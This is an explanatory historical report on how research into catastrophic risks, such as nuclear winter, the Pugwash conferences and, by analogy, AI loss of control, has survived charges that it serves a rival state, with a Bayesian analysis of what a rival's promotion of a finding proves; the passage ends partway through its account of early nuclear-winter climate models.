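# How research on catastrophic risks survives the charge that it serves a rival power

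## What does it mean to say that risk research serves a rival?

Risk research is the study of how a technology could cause a catastrophe, including by accident. Physicists and climate scientists have done it for nuclear weapons, biologists for recombinant DNA (genes from one organism spliced into another), and computer scientists for artificial intelligence. When a government values the technology in a contest with another state, officials tend to answer warnings of disaster by saying that only the enemy gains from such talk. American officials gave this answer to critics of the nuclear arms race in 1982, and officials still give it today. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, quotes President Trump as saying of the resistance to AI and data centres that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

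The charge of serving a rival is the claim that a piece of risk research, or the people who do it, helps a hostile state. In this report, research survives the charge when scientists go on doing it, publish it, remain free to reach results their government dislikes, and can discuss it with scientists of the other side. Survival doesn't require influence on policy, so research can survive even if a government ignores a laboratory's findings for thirty years. It may survive because of a patron, meaning a person or body with standing in the state who protects and pays for the research. Or it may survive only as licensed research, which a state permits and often uses while keeping the power to stop it.

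For AI, the catastrophe in question is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Most of the evidence on how rival states treat research on catastrophic risks comes from the Cold War, the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to the Soviet collapse in 1991. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in 1945, the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and both had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and a first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972. Biologists argued over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, when relations were calmer. Relations then soured. In December 1979, NATO decided to place new American missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Ronald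 Reagan became president in 1981 and expanded American forces. Nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the earth, became public in 1983. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites.

### Five versions of the charge

"It helps the enemy" can mean at least five things:

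1. Invention: the rival made the finding up.
2. Direction: the rival directs or pays the researchers.
3. Amplification: the rival spreads the finding.
4. One-sided restraint: the rival gains because only one side will heed the finding.
5. Leakage: the rival learns secrets through contact with the researchers.

The charge that a rival invented a risk is a claim about where the idea came from, so dates and documents can settle it. A planted data set would support the charge, as would testimony from a defector who had worked on the fabrication. An earlier publication at home, or an independent derivation from open data, would refute it.

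One version of the charge is that the rival directs the research through orders or money. Written instructions would confirm this, especially if a conclusion changed after they arrived. Payment is weaker evidence, because people also fund work they already agree with. It is hard to argue that a rival directs a researcher who keeps publishing results it dislikes. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) addresses this version of the charge by requiring people who act for foreign principals to register, but sharing a foreign government's opinion does not make someone its agent.

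The claim that a rival amplifies the research is the easiest to confirm, since anyone can read the rival's newspapers. If those newspapers ignored or censored the research, that would count against the claim. Amplification also reflects least on the scientists, who do not choose who quotes them.

The charge of one-sided restraint concerns what the two governments do. The scientists may be honest and correct, and their country may still lose something if it slows down and the rival does not. A rival that publicised the warning abroad while pressing ahead at home would fit this version. A rival that took the same precautions would not, provided there was verification, meaning that one side could check the other's statements or conduct. The size of the loss also depends on who bears the catastrophe. A country that abandons a reactor design prone to explode, while its rival builds more reactors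 of that type, loses some electricity but avoids explosions in its own reactors.

Leakage is a matter for counter-intelligence, which has to establish whether specific unpublished information reached the other side, and through whom. Meetings that discuss only published work carry little risk of it.

These claims are logically independent of one another and of whether the finding is true. Soviet newspapers gave prominence for decades to racial segregation in the American South, but the segregation was real, and Moscow did not direct most of the people who documented it. A leak can likewise accompany a sound finding. The claims are still correlated, because a rival that pays for a finding will usually promote it too, so direction makes amplification more likely. How strongly promotion suggests that the rival paid for a finding, or that the finding is false, depends on how the rival chooses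 what to promote.

### When a rival's promotion is evidence

Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact. Let T be the proposition that a finding is true, and let R be the event that the rival promotes it. Then

odds of T after R = odds of T before R × P(R if T) / P(R if not T).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader gives the finding a 30% chance of being true, or odds of 3 to 7, before learning what the rival thinks of it. The table shows the calculation for three rivals with different habits.

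| The rival's habit | Promotes if true | Promotes if false | Likelihood ratio of promotion | Chance of truth after promotion | Chance of truth after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes anything that embarrasses its opponent | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Holds back true findings that would also count against its own programme | 45% | 90% | 0.5 | 18% | 70% |
| Has its own scientists check first | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% | 10% |

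If a rival promotes findings without regard to whether they are true, neither its promotion nor its silence is evidence about a finding. An official who wants promotion to count against a finding therefore has to argue that the rival spreads falsehoods more readily than truths. Sometimes that argument is reasonable. In July 1982, the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, told Congress that forged American documents had turned up abroad in each of the three preceding months, including a State Department cable that tied the CIA to the Polish Solidarity movement. A paper that surfaces through a channel used for such forgeries deserves less trust.

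A direct check can change the probability that a finding is true much more than this discount does. Suppose other scientists repeat the calculation, and a repetition succeeds 95% of the time when a finding is true and 5% of the time when it is false. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the discounted probability from 18% to about 80%. The charge therefore matters most where nobody can repeat the work.

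A rival's promotion of a finding is evidence for that finding only if the rival would lose something were the finding false. A government that halted part of its own programme in response to the finding would provide such evidence, but one that merely published it would not.

The same arithmetic applies to whether the rival directs a group. Suppose the prior chance that it does is 2%. If the rival would promote the group's work 95% of the time when it directs the group, and 90% of the time when the group is independent but its work is convenient, then promotion raises the chance to 2.1%. If the rival would promote convenient work by independent groups only 10% of the time, promotion would raise the chance to 16%.

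There is some evidence of how the Soviet side chose what to support. The FBI report printed in the Congressional Record's *Young Releases FBI Report* (1983) describes a letter from Yuri Zhukov, chairman of the Soviet Peace Committee, that a West Berlin newspaper published that January. Zhukov told West European peace groups that the Eastern bloc's organisations would not attend their conference in May because its participants held East and West equally responsible and asked both superpowers to withdraw their nuclear weapons from Europe. In this instance, Moscow judged a statement by whom it blamed. If a rival promotes a finding on that basis, the promotion gives a reader who already knows whom the finding blames no further evidence about whether it is true.

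### The nuclear freeze movement

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is a good case for testing the five versions, because the FBI and a congressional committee both investigated Soviet influence on it and left public records. It was a political campaign rather than research, although one of its founders, Randall Forsberg, researched defence policy. The campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 it held a demonstration in New York that The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* called the largest in the nation's history. On 5 August, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the House of Representatives rejected a resolution for an immediate negotiated freeze, by a margin of two votes, and backed one for a freeze after deep reductions to equal levels.

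Two months later Reagan (1982), in *Remarks in Columbus to Members of Ohio Veterans Organizations*, mentioned the demonstrators he had passed on the way in. He said their movement was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating honest and sincere people, but he named no country. At a press conference on 11 November, a reporter asked for evidence of foreign involvement. Reagan replied that there was plenty, and that foreign agents had gone to "help instigate and help create and keep such a movement going". A White House memorandum in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982* folder contains the exchange.

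Saying that a rival "helped create" the nuclear freeze campaign comes close to saying that the rival invented it, and this version of the charge is the weakest. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, Forsberg took the president's main source to be a Reader's Digest article, Barron (1982), *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*. By her account, one of the article's allegations was that the campaign held its founding meeting a month after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had mentioned a freeze in a speech. Brezhnev spoke in February 1981, but Forsberg's call for a freeze had circulated since 1980, the year in which *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* also places the campaign's origin.

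Direction needs more care, because the World Peace Council was a front organisation, a body that appears independent but is directed by a state or party. According to the FBI, the International Department of the Soviet Communist Party sent such fronts their instructions and arranged Soviet funding for them. The Communist Party USA also took Soviet money, which the KGB delivered, and in 1979 it set up an American chapter of the Council, the US Peace Council, with party members in the key posts. Soviet officials called all this active measures, which included influence operations, a state's covert efforts to shape opinion in another country.

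The US Peace Council then joined the coalition behind the New York demonstration as one of more than a hundred national sponsors. It had at least one seat on the executive committee, where its representatives argued that the protest should target only American weapons. The committee settled on a call to all nuclear governments, with a "primary focus" on the American one. C. W. Bill Young, the Florida congressman who released the FBI report in March 1983, told the House that the Soviets had successfully shifted the demonstration's focus. The report partly supports him, since it describes pressure at the highest levels of the committee. But it also includes the committee's own explanation, which was that the Soviet Union already endorsed a freeze by both sides and the marchers wanted to change Washington's position. A committee with no communist members might well have chosen the same focus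 for the same reason.

The FBI did not believe that the Soviets directly controlled the freeze movement as a whole or had a dominant role in it, nor that they were mainly responsible for the turnout in New York, which it put at nearly a million. It added a caution from a 1981 interagency memorandum that the exact Soviet contribution is "impossible to determine objectively" when a movement's policies coincide with Soviet aims. The arithmetic above has the same difficulty, since people who wanted a freeze for their own reasons would have carried much the same placards as people under instruction to want one.

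The House Intelligence Committee concluded less than later accounts suggest. It heard the CIA and the FBI in closed session in July 1982 and released an edited record in December. Its chairman, Edward Boland, said then that Soviet agents had "no significant influence on the nuclear freeze movement" and that the hearings gave no evidence of Soviet direction or manipulation. Siegel attributes this judgement to the committee, speaking through its chairman. But the American Bar Association's intelligence newsletter, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" 01/01/1983-02/28/1983* folder, notes that the committee took no vote and that Young, who presided over the press conference, disagreed. The newsletter's own view of Boland was unfavourable. Testimony from the FBI's witness, Edward O'Malley, offered some support to both men. He declined to credit communist groups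 with the turnout at the event but testified to their "significant involvement" in planning it. Time's *The KGB* reports his view that the KGB had not manipulated the American movement "significantly".

Nobody seriously disputed amplification. Soviet leaders endorsed the freeze in public, and a Pravda correspondent boasted that he had watched the New York march for seven hours without seeing one anti-Soviet placard. The White House ended up defending roughly this claim. In a talking point of January 1983, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* folder, it said that the hearings supported the president on Soviet "attempts to influence" the movement. The hearings did support that, but in November he had spoken of agents who helped to create the movement. The Wall Street Journal made a similar move in an editorial of 20 December, arguing that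 when O'Malley declined to credit communists with the turnout, he was denying something that not even the movement's harshest critic had alleged. Reagan had come close to alleging it less than six weeks before. An accuser who starts by alleging invention or direction can nearly always fall back on amplification, which is usually true but was never the damaging part of the charge.

The respectable version of the charge was that a freeze would restrain only one side, and Reagan argued it openly. He said in Columbus that a freeze would cancel the B-1 bomber, and that Soviet negotiators would have no reason to give anything up if the Americans gave up their weapons "without trading for anything". In November he added that the Soviets favoured a freeze because they were ahead. The first argument fits a unilateral halt better than the negotiated one that the campaign proposed. The second depended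 on the balance of forces, not on what the KGB was doing in New York. According to a television report the next day, most experts disagreed with Reagan and thought the two sides were roughly equal, while Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held that the United States was behind.

Leakage hardly came up. The KGB did ask its contacts for information, but about the movement's slogans, platforms and plans for demonstrations. O'Malley also testified that members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences sought out foreign colleagues who might "legitimately have concerns" about nuclear weapons, and encouraged them to use their influence for views that coincided with Moscow's. An American physicist with such concerns could do little to prove that they were his own. By 1982, such physicists had been meeting Soviet academicians for twenty-five years at the Pugwash conferences, a form of unofficial dialogue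 between experts from rival states known as Track 2.

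## How did Pugwash outlast the claim that it was a Soviet front?

Pugwash grew out of a piece of risk research. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat and its crew of twenty-three, one of whom died. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, analysed the radioactivity. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalls deducing that the bomb had three stages, in which fission set off fusion and fusion set off more fission. This design produced a huge amount of fallout, which the American authorities were trying to conceal. He took the result to the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

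Russell wrote a public warning about thermonuclear war and sent it to Albert Einstein, who signed it shortly before his death in April 1955. Russell wanted signatories from the political left and right. Eleven people signed, nine of them Nobel laureates, including the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a Communist. On 9 July 1955 Russell read out the text, now known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, at Caxton Hall in London. The signatories promised to avoid wording that would please one side more than the other, and they called on scientists to meet and discuss how to avert the danger.

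Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist with interests in steel, coal and railways, offered to pay for the meeting anonymously if it took place in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. Russell's circle disliked the condition. According to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020), they also turned down the shipowner Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the scientists to meet in Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi instead, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956 ended that plan, and Russell went back to Eaton.

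Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met at Eaton's lodge in July 1957. About 70% were physicists. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants broadly agreed about the hazards of nuclear energy, its international control and the responsibilities of scientists, and set up a Continuing Committee to organise more conferences. Its members were Russell, Rotblat and Cecil Powell from Britain, Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States and Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union.

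The organisers worried about appearances from the start. Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist, had helped arrange the meeting and appears in the group photograph, but Rotblat and Russell left him out of the official count to make the gathering look more centrist. Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet delegation's translator, who worked for the KGB, is also in the photograph.

### Private but not secret

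The committee decided whom to invite, often on the recommendation of someone already involved, and attending once did not entitle a scientist to another invitation. Scientists came as individuals and represented no government. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, Kraft and Sachse (2020) compare the working rule to the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Participants read one another's papers in advance, argued around a table for three to five days, and continued their discussions on walks and at picnics. Journalists were not admitted. The leadership called this "private but not secret", because the organisers sent the proceedings to all participants and to heads of government.

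Large public meetings were rarer. In September 1958, after a conference in Kitzbühel, Austria, nearly 10,000 people filled a hall in Vienna to hear Russell and nine other speakers. At the meeting, the conference participants issued the Vienna Declaration, a statement on ending war and the arms race that they had adopted unanimously after several drafts.

Eaton's office sent a questionnaire about future Pugwash meetings to 35,000 scientists. Most of the Western scientists who answered preferred small groups working on specific problems, while an overwhelming majority of the Soviet ones wanted large open meetings aimed at public opinion. The response rate was 83% in the Soviet Union and 20% in the West. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the survey in the Soviet Union, so the Soviet answers are better evidence of what the Academy wanted than of what 5,000 scientists independently thought. But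 they do show that Moscow first hoped to get publicity from Pugwash.

### The Senate's fifteen conclusions

In May 1961 the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page analysis of the Pugwash conferences. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded after the war, quoted all fifteen of the staff's conclusions in a newsletter. Most of them fit one of the five versions of the charge.

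| Version of the charge | What the Senate staff concluded |
|---|---|
| Invention | People with records of supporting Communist causes, including a leading French Communist, helped to start the conferences. |
| Direction | The Soviet Academy, itself under party discipline, chose the Soviet delegates, who sought ideological leadership and pressed for unanimity. Eaton, a Soviet sympathiser, made the meetings possible. Moscow gave honours to him and to some American participants. |
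| Amplification | The Soviet press and the American Communist press were uniformly sympathetic. |
| One-sided restraint | The tone of the meetings weakened American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression, and Soviet delegates used them to put pressure on American nuclear policy. |
| Leakage | The full proceedings went to Khrushchev but never to the public. |

The staff were partly right about the origins. Joliot-Curie, the leading French Communist, signed the Manifesto, and Sachse credits him with adding the call for a conference that led to Pugwash. He was also president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes as Communist-led and as hostile to American but not to Soviet nuclear weapons. But Rotblat and Rabinowitch had already begun planning a conference with Soviet scientists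 soon after Stalin's death in 1953, and by 1955 they had written the agenda that the first meeting used. Russell, a firm anti-communist, insisted on keeping the World Federation out. An American explosion and Rotblat's analysis of its fallout had revealed the danger.

Eaton's money is weak evidence of Soviet direction because it came from American steel and railways. When the three American members of the committee publicly disowned him in 1960, they wrote that he had never tried to influence who came or what they concluded. That account was too favorable to him, since in September 1959 he had telegraphed the committee asking it to immediately endorse Khrushchev's plan for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch refused, arguing that scientists from both sides could meet only if they did not take sides in public.

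The staff had a better argument, which was that the Soviet scientists came as a disciplined group while the Americans came as individuals. If everybody has to agree on a final statement, and one delegation has instructions it cannot depart from while the others are free to compromise, the statement will drift towards that delegation's position. This will happen even if no American takes orders from anyone and every participant is sincere. An investigation of payments or letters could not uncover this form of direction.

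The Vienna Declaration, a rough test of the claim, was much closer to the Western position than to the Soviet one. The Soviet Union had been calling for complete nuclear disarmament since the early 1950s. The Declaration did not make disarmament an overall aim, and it said that arms reductions should follow the growth of mutual trust, which the participants thought did not yet exist. The Senate staff also conceded that their complaint about enforced unanimity might not apply to the latest conference, held in Moscow.

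Three of the fifteen conclusions describe only what the Soviet delegates "sought" to do. They did try, but the Continuing Committee declined two requests that a front organisation would have found hard to refuse. In 1960 the Soviet government was planning a world congress on disarmament in Moscow, and the chemist Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, asked the committee to send delegates. Some members were willing, but Rotblat objected that the congress was an obvious propaganda exercise and would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. It also declined Topchiev's request for a message of solidarity with the American chemist Linus Pauling, whom the same Senate subcommittee was pressing to name the people who had circulated his petition against nuclear tests.

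Soviet and Chinese newspapers did amplify the Vienna meeting, covering it in great detail while it made little impression in America. But the staff's complaints about friendly Communist newspapers and about secrecy are hard to reconcile, since a meeting that issues no statement and admits no reporters gives a propagandist very little to print. The fifteen conclusions include no allegation that a participant gave away a secret. The staff's remark about Khrushchev is also misleading, because the organisers sent the proceedings to other heads of government too.

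The charge that Pugwash encouraged one-sided restraint was the hardest to answer. Soviet scientists could fully agree with Americans about nuclear tests and still have no way to hold their government to that position. In early September 1961, a few months after the Senate staff published its analysis, the Soviet Union broke a three-year moratorium and resumed testing. Rotblat later wrote that this cast a deep shadow over the Pugwash conference in Vermont that month. The United States resumed its own tests within weeks, so the restraint was not one-sided for long. But the Soviet government had chosen when to end the moratorium, and the discussions at Pugwash had given no protection against that.

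The subcommittee returned to Pugwash in a 1964 sequel, and O'Malley repeated the accusation in his 1982 testimony. His description of Soviet academicians fits the Soviet side of Pugwash fairly well, but it does not show that their foreign colleagues got their worries from Moscow.

### The break with Eaton

Eaton broke his promise of anonymity. He attended almost every early conference, spoke at the closing ceremony in Vienna, and let reporters confuse the scientists' meetings with other gatherings at his lodge. In a May 1958 television interview, he said American agencies spied on citizens more extensively than Hitler's had. He called for the dismissal of the secretary of state. In May 1960, just after Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris over an American spy plane, Eaton met him at Orly airport and chatted with him for twenty minutes in front of the cameras. The Soviet government had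 already announced that Eaton would receive the Lenin Peace Prize.

None of this suggests that Eaton was under Soviet orders. He believed that Russians who saw American houses and cars would want the same and lose interest in war. The US government also didn't treat him as a security risk in every respect. While senators were denouncing him, the government was building its secret nuclear shelter beneath a hotel his railway owned.

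Eaton's involvement kept away people Pugwash needed. Rabinowitch wrote to Rotblat in 1959 that Pugwash could ignore suspicions about its respectability if it wanted to stir up the world's scientists and public opinion, but that it needed the trust of "establishments" if it wanted to carry messages between governments. For that, he wanted people such as military strategists and official science advisers to take part. An adviser with a security clearance had a lot to lose by attending what newspapers called Eaton's conference. American foundations were also reluctant to give money, partly because Pugwash looked political and partly because Eaton seemed to be paying already.

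The problem became most serious over the Moscow conference, which the committee had planned for April 1960 but postponed because too few suitable Americans accepted. During the summer, with a presidential election approaching, several who had accepted withdrew, and Rotblat postponed it again. On 10 September Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT whom many expected to advise John F. Kennedy, explained to a baffled Topchiev that American scientists were afraid of attacks at home. Topchiev made things worse by trying to reassure him that the Soviet Union held Pugwash in the highest regard.

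Three days later a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that his next scientists' conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and the other two American committee members, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied in a letter to the newspapers, printed in full in the Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960). They wrote that scientists had started the conferences and ran them, and that Eaton could attend future ones only as a guest. They also denied his story about the State Department, saying that nobody had yet explored holding a conference in the United States and that the Soviet scientists had offered Moscow because the first five had all been in the West.

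Pugwash already had funders besides Eaton. An Austrian foundation had paid for most of the 1958 and 1959 conferences in Austria, although Eaton gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that donors raised for American travel to the first. In the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences usually paid. Kraft and colleagues note that this brought stability and perhaps prestige, but also tied the conferences more closely to governments. Eaton's assistant Betty Royon, whose staff had typed and distributed the proceedings, also lost her role. For the Moscow conference the committee agreed to replace her with Pavlichenko, so the Western members' effort to protect themselves from the charge of serving Moscow had given the secretariat to a KGB man.

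Historians disagree about how much Pugwash owed to Eaton. Sachse holds that there would have been no conferences without him, but that his publicity was incompatible with a discreet channel between governments. A more favourable view is that he was a serious internationalist with a programme of his own. Since 1955 he had been bringing scholars to the lodge for private talks, boat trips and long dinners, with everyone speaking only for themselves, and the scientists adopted much of this format. In June 1960 the committee resolved to write a history of Pugwash to correct the impression that he was the founder. Rotblat's 1962 history presented him as little more than a source of funds.

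The dispute is partly about why the early meetings went well. Rotblat's explanation was that physicists knew one another's work and trusted one another's integrity. Eaton's admirers can point to the 1959 conference at Baden, near Vienna, which the scientists organised without his money or his office and which went badly. Rotblat himself blamed poor organisation. But Eaton's own meeting on the Middle East in August 1956, held at the same seaside lodge as the early success, became so acrimonious that he cancelled a day's discussion and took everybody out on the river. The setting evidently helped, but it could not bring people to agree if they had no other reason to.

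The Moscow conference finally took place at the end of November 1960, after Kennedy's victory. Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow attended, and both soon went to work for the new president. Other government advisers, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, came to later meetings. In London, officials who had once dismissed the Pugwash conferences as "communist front gatherings" asked John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority to assemble a reliable team for Moscow. The officials were soon backing conferences in Britain and trying to influence what the British delegates would say. Rotblat complained that once Western governments decided Pugwash was genuine, they tried to use it just as the Soviet government had.

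This change of patrons explains Pugwash's survival better than any rebuttal of the charge does. Sachse argues that the conferences could become a channel between governments only on the terms the Americans had insisted on in 1960, which included the break with Eaton. The break was aimed at the few dozen Americans whose attendance would make the accusation look absurd. Once the president's science adviser was a Pugwash veteran, a senator who called Pugwash a Soviet front had to explain why that adviser had attended. The break did not silence the accusers, since the Senate staff devoted twelve pages to Eaton eight months later. Kennedy's election surely mattered as well, and a President Nixon might have kept his advisers at home.

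Respectability made Pugwash less likely to say things that governments did not want to hear. At the September meeting, Wiesner wanted Pauling to stay away from Moscow because of the publicity he would attract. Russell was already moving towards street protest. The people who remained were increasingly those whom governments trusted. The historian Paul Rubinson goes further, arguing that scientists, including those in Pugwash, helped to preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and to put a complete test ban out of reach.

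### The Soviet delegation

Soviet scientists always needed the leadership's permission to attend Pugwash conferences, and sometimes went at its request. The state selected people it considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Pavlichenko's constant presence limited what they could say in sessions, although a Soviet scientist might speak more freely on a walk with a Western colleague he trusted.

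Scientific distinction mattered as well as political reliability. The Academy of Sciences did not want its delegates to look less distinguished than the Westerners, and according to Rotblat it used its considerable influence to send its best people. He lists physicists such as Lev Artsimovich, Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm, and says they were not afraid to speak their minds whether or not they agreed with official policy. For Rotblat, then, a genuine scientist was someone willing to depart from the official line.

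Party membership was a poor guide to which was which. Topchiev, a party member and a senior figure in the Soviet establishment, presented the proposal for a disarmament congress to the committee. After the committee turned it down, he took Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it. The story rests on Rotblat's memory of a private conversation forty years earlier, and he had good reason to like it. It is still believable, because a loyal Soviet official could reasonably conclude that his country would gain more from a channel to Washington than from another group of foreign guests at a congress.

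Each propaganda success made Pugwash less useful to Moscow as a channel, because it frightened off the Americans who had access to power. In 1960 the Soviet members accepted private meetings, restrictions on publicity and the sidelining of Eaton, whom their own government had just honoured. They gave up most of what they had originally wanted from Pugwash to keep the Americans coming. The Soviet leadership kept allowing its scientists to take part because it preferred the channel to the propaganda, and the channel would have been much less useful if the Western scientists had been easier to manipulate.

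### The argument over missile defence

The channel may also have changed policy, and the most interesting candidate is missile defence. In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Many American scientists came to think these weapons dangerous, although they look harmless. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack only if 100 of its warheads would get through in reply. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the country needs 200. The rival then enlarges its defence, and so on. Defences may also make a crisis more dangerous, because an imperfect defence works best against the few missiles an enemy has left after being struck first.

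The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this case at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The Soviet participants were not persuaded. That autumn the Soviet general Nikolai Talensky published an article defending missile defence, and in June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still telling President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. Yet in May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each.

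In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista attributes this reversal partly to Pugwash and a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of it. His evidence is largely who took part and how their views changed. Influential academicians, among them Artsimovich and the Academy's vice-president, Mikhail Millionshchikov, kept meeting American opponents of missile defence for years, and the Soviet scientists gradually came to accept the American argument. They were also well placed to pass it on. Kraft and Sachse cite what Evangelista calls the "paradox of state strength": scientists in a centralised dictatorship had less freedom to dissent than Western ones but readier access to decision-makers. If he is right, American scientists were changing Soviet nuclear policy, the opposite of the influence the Senate staff had alleged.

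There are good reasons for doubt. Soviet engineers were building a missile defence around Moscow and could see its shortcomings for themselves. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on Soviet nuclear weapons and did not attend Pugwash, urged the leadership in July 1967 to accept an American proposal for a mutual halt. That September the United States announced that it would deploy its own system, which gave Moscow a strong motive to bargain. Documents are unlikely to settle the question soon, because many remain classified and, as Kraft and Sachse point out, Pugwash's leaders preferred to conduct sensitive business orally.

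The timing favours the sceptics. Kosygin had not changed his mind after more than three years of discussion following Udaipur, whereas Moscow agreed to negotiate within a year of the American announcement. But the wish to stop an American system does not by itself explain why the Soviet government accepted tight limits on its own system. Somebody also had to persuade it that a defence could leave a country less safe, and Soviet scientists had been hearing that argument at Pugwash since 1964.

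## Why could Soviet scientists publish on nuclear winter?

In the autumn of 1983, American and Soviet scientists both presented calculations and concluded that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to bring frost to much of the northern hemisphere for weeks or months. It is more surprising that the Soviet scientists could present theirs, because the Soviet government published neither its plans for a nuclear war nor estimates of how many of its citizens would die in one. Yet it let a small group of mathematicians and physicists warn that the survivors would freeze, in talks to audiences in Sicily, Washington and the Vatican.

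### From burning cities to a colder earth

A nuclear fireball sets fire to whatever will burn across a wide area. Some of the fuel turns into soot, which absorbs sunlight well, and hot air carries it upwards. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but almost no rain forms in the stratosphere above, so smoke that gets there lasts much longer. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, stress the importance of firestorms, in which winds blow in from every side towards a central column of hot air that can lift smoke into the stratosphere. Sunlight then warms the smoke and makes it rise further, winds spread it around the globe, and the ground below gets less light and cools.

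Physicists express the darkness of a smoke layer as its optical depth, written τ. If the smoke only absorbs light and the sun is directly overhead, the fraction of sunlight that reaches the ground is

e^(−τ).

For an optical depth of 3, this gives e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, so about 5% of the light gets through. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its rays cross twice as much smoke, and the fraction falls by a factor of twenty to e^(−6), or about 0.25%.

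Unlike soot, dust mostly scatters light, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. Scientists therefore distinguish absorption optical depth from extinction optical depth, which also counts scattered light as lost. The Soviet group confused the two, with large consequences.

### Four calculations

In 1982, Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist at the Max Planck Institute in Mainz, and John Birks of the University of Colorado drew attention to the smoke from fires in a nuclear war. Their paper appeared in *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. According to Goure's *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985), they assumed that about 14,700 warheads with a total yield of 5,700 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) would hit most Northern Hemisphere cities of more than 100,000 people, along with military and industrial sites. Forest fires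 would burn a million square kilometres over two months, and oil and gas would burn about as fast as the world was then using them. Crutzen and Birks estimated that the smoke would cut sunlight at the ground by a factor of between 2 and 150. They did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

Five Americans, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, modeled the climate effects of nuclear war in a paper known by their initials as TTAPS. They drew on earlier studies of dust storms on Mars, which they had begun applying to nuclear war in 1981. At first they considered only dust, and they added smoke after Crutzen and Birks pointed to it. Their model followed a single column of air that represented the global average. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), their main case assumed 10,400 weapons with a total yield of 5,000 megatons,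 a fifth of it on cities and industry, which put 225 million tons of smoke into the air. In this scenario, sunlight in northern mid-latitudes fell by more than 95% for over a week. The average surface temperature fell from 13°C to about −17°C within a month and stayed below freezing for about three months.

TTAPS also modeled an attack of only 100 megatons, aimed entirely at about 100 cities. Because cities contain so much flammable material, it produced 130 million tons of smoke, more than half as much as the main case, with one-fiftieth of the explosive power. The first weeks were almost as cold, although TTAPS assumed different smoke properties for this case. An attack of 3,000 megatons that avoided cities had milder effects. Sagan concluded that beyond a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, an attacking country would destroy itself even if nobody fired back.

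A model of a single column of air has no winds to move the smoke and no oceans to warm the land. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgi Stenchikov, of the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow, were the first to put nuclear smoke into a three-dimensional climate model. The atmospheric part was an American model from 1971. According to Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, it had two layers of air up to about 12 kilometres, on a grid of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude. About 360 columns covered the whole earth, and one in central Europe would have been more than twice the size of France. The Soviet BESM-6 computer needed 40 hours to simulate a year, while an American Cray-1 would have needed about eight minutes. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov assumed a 10,000-megaton war, twice the size of the main TTAPS case,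 and found that temperatures over the United States fell by about 40°C.

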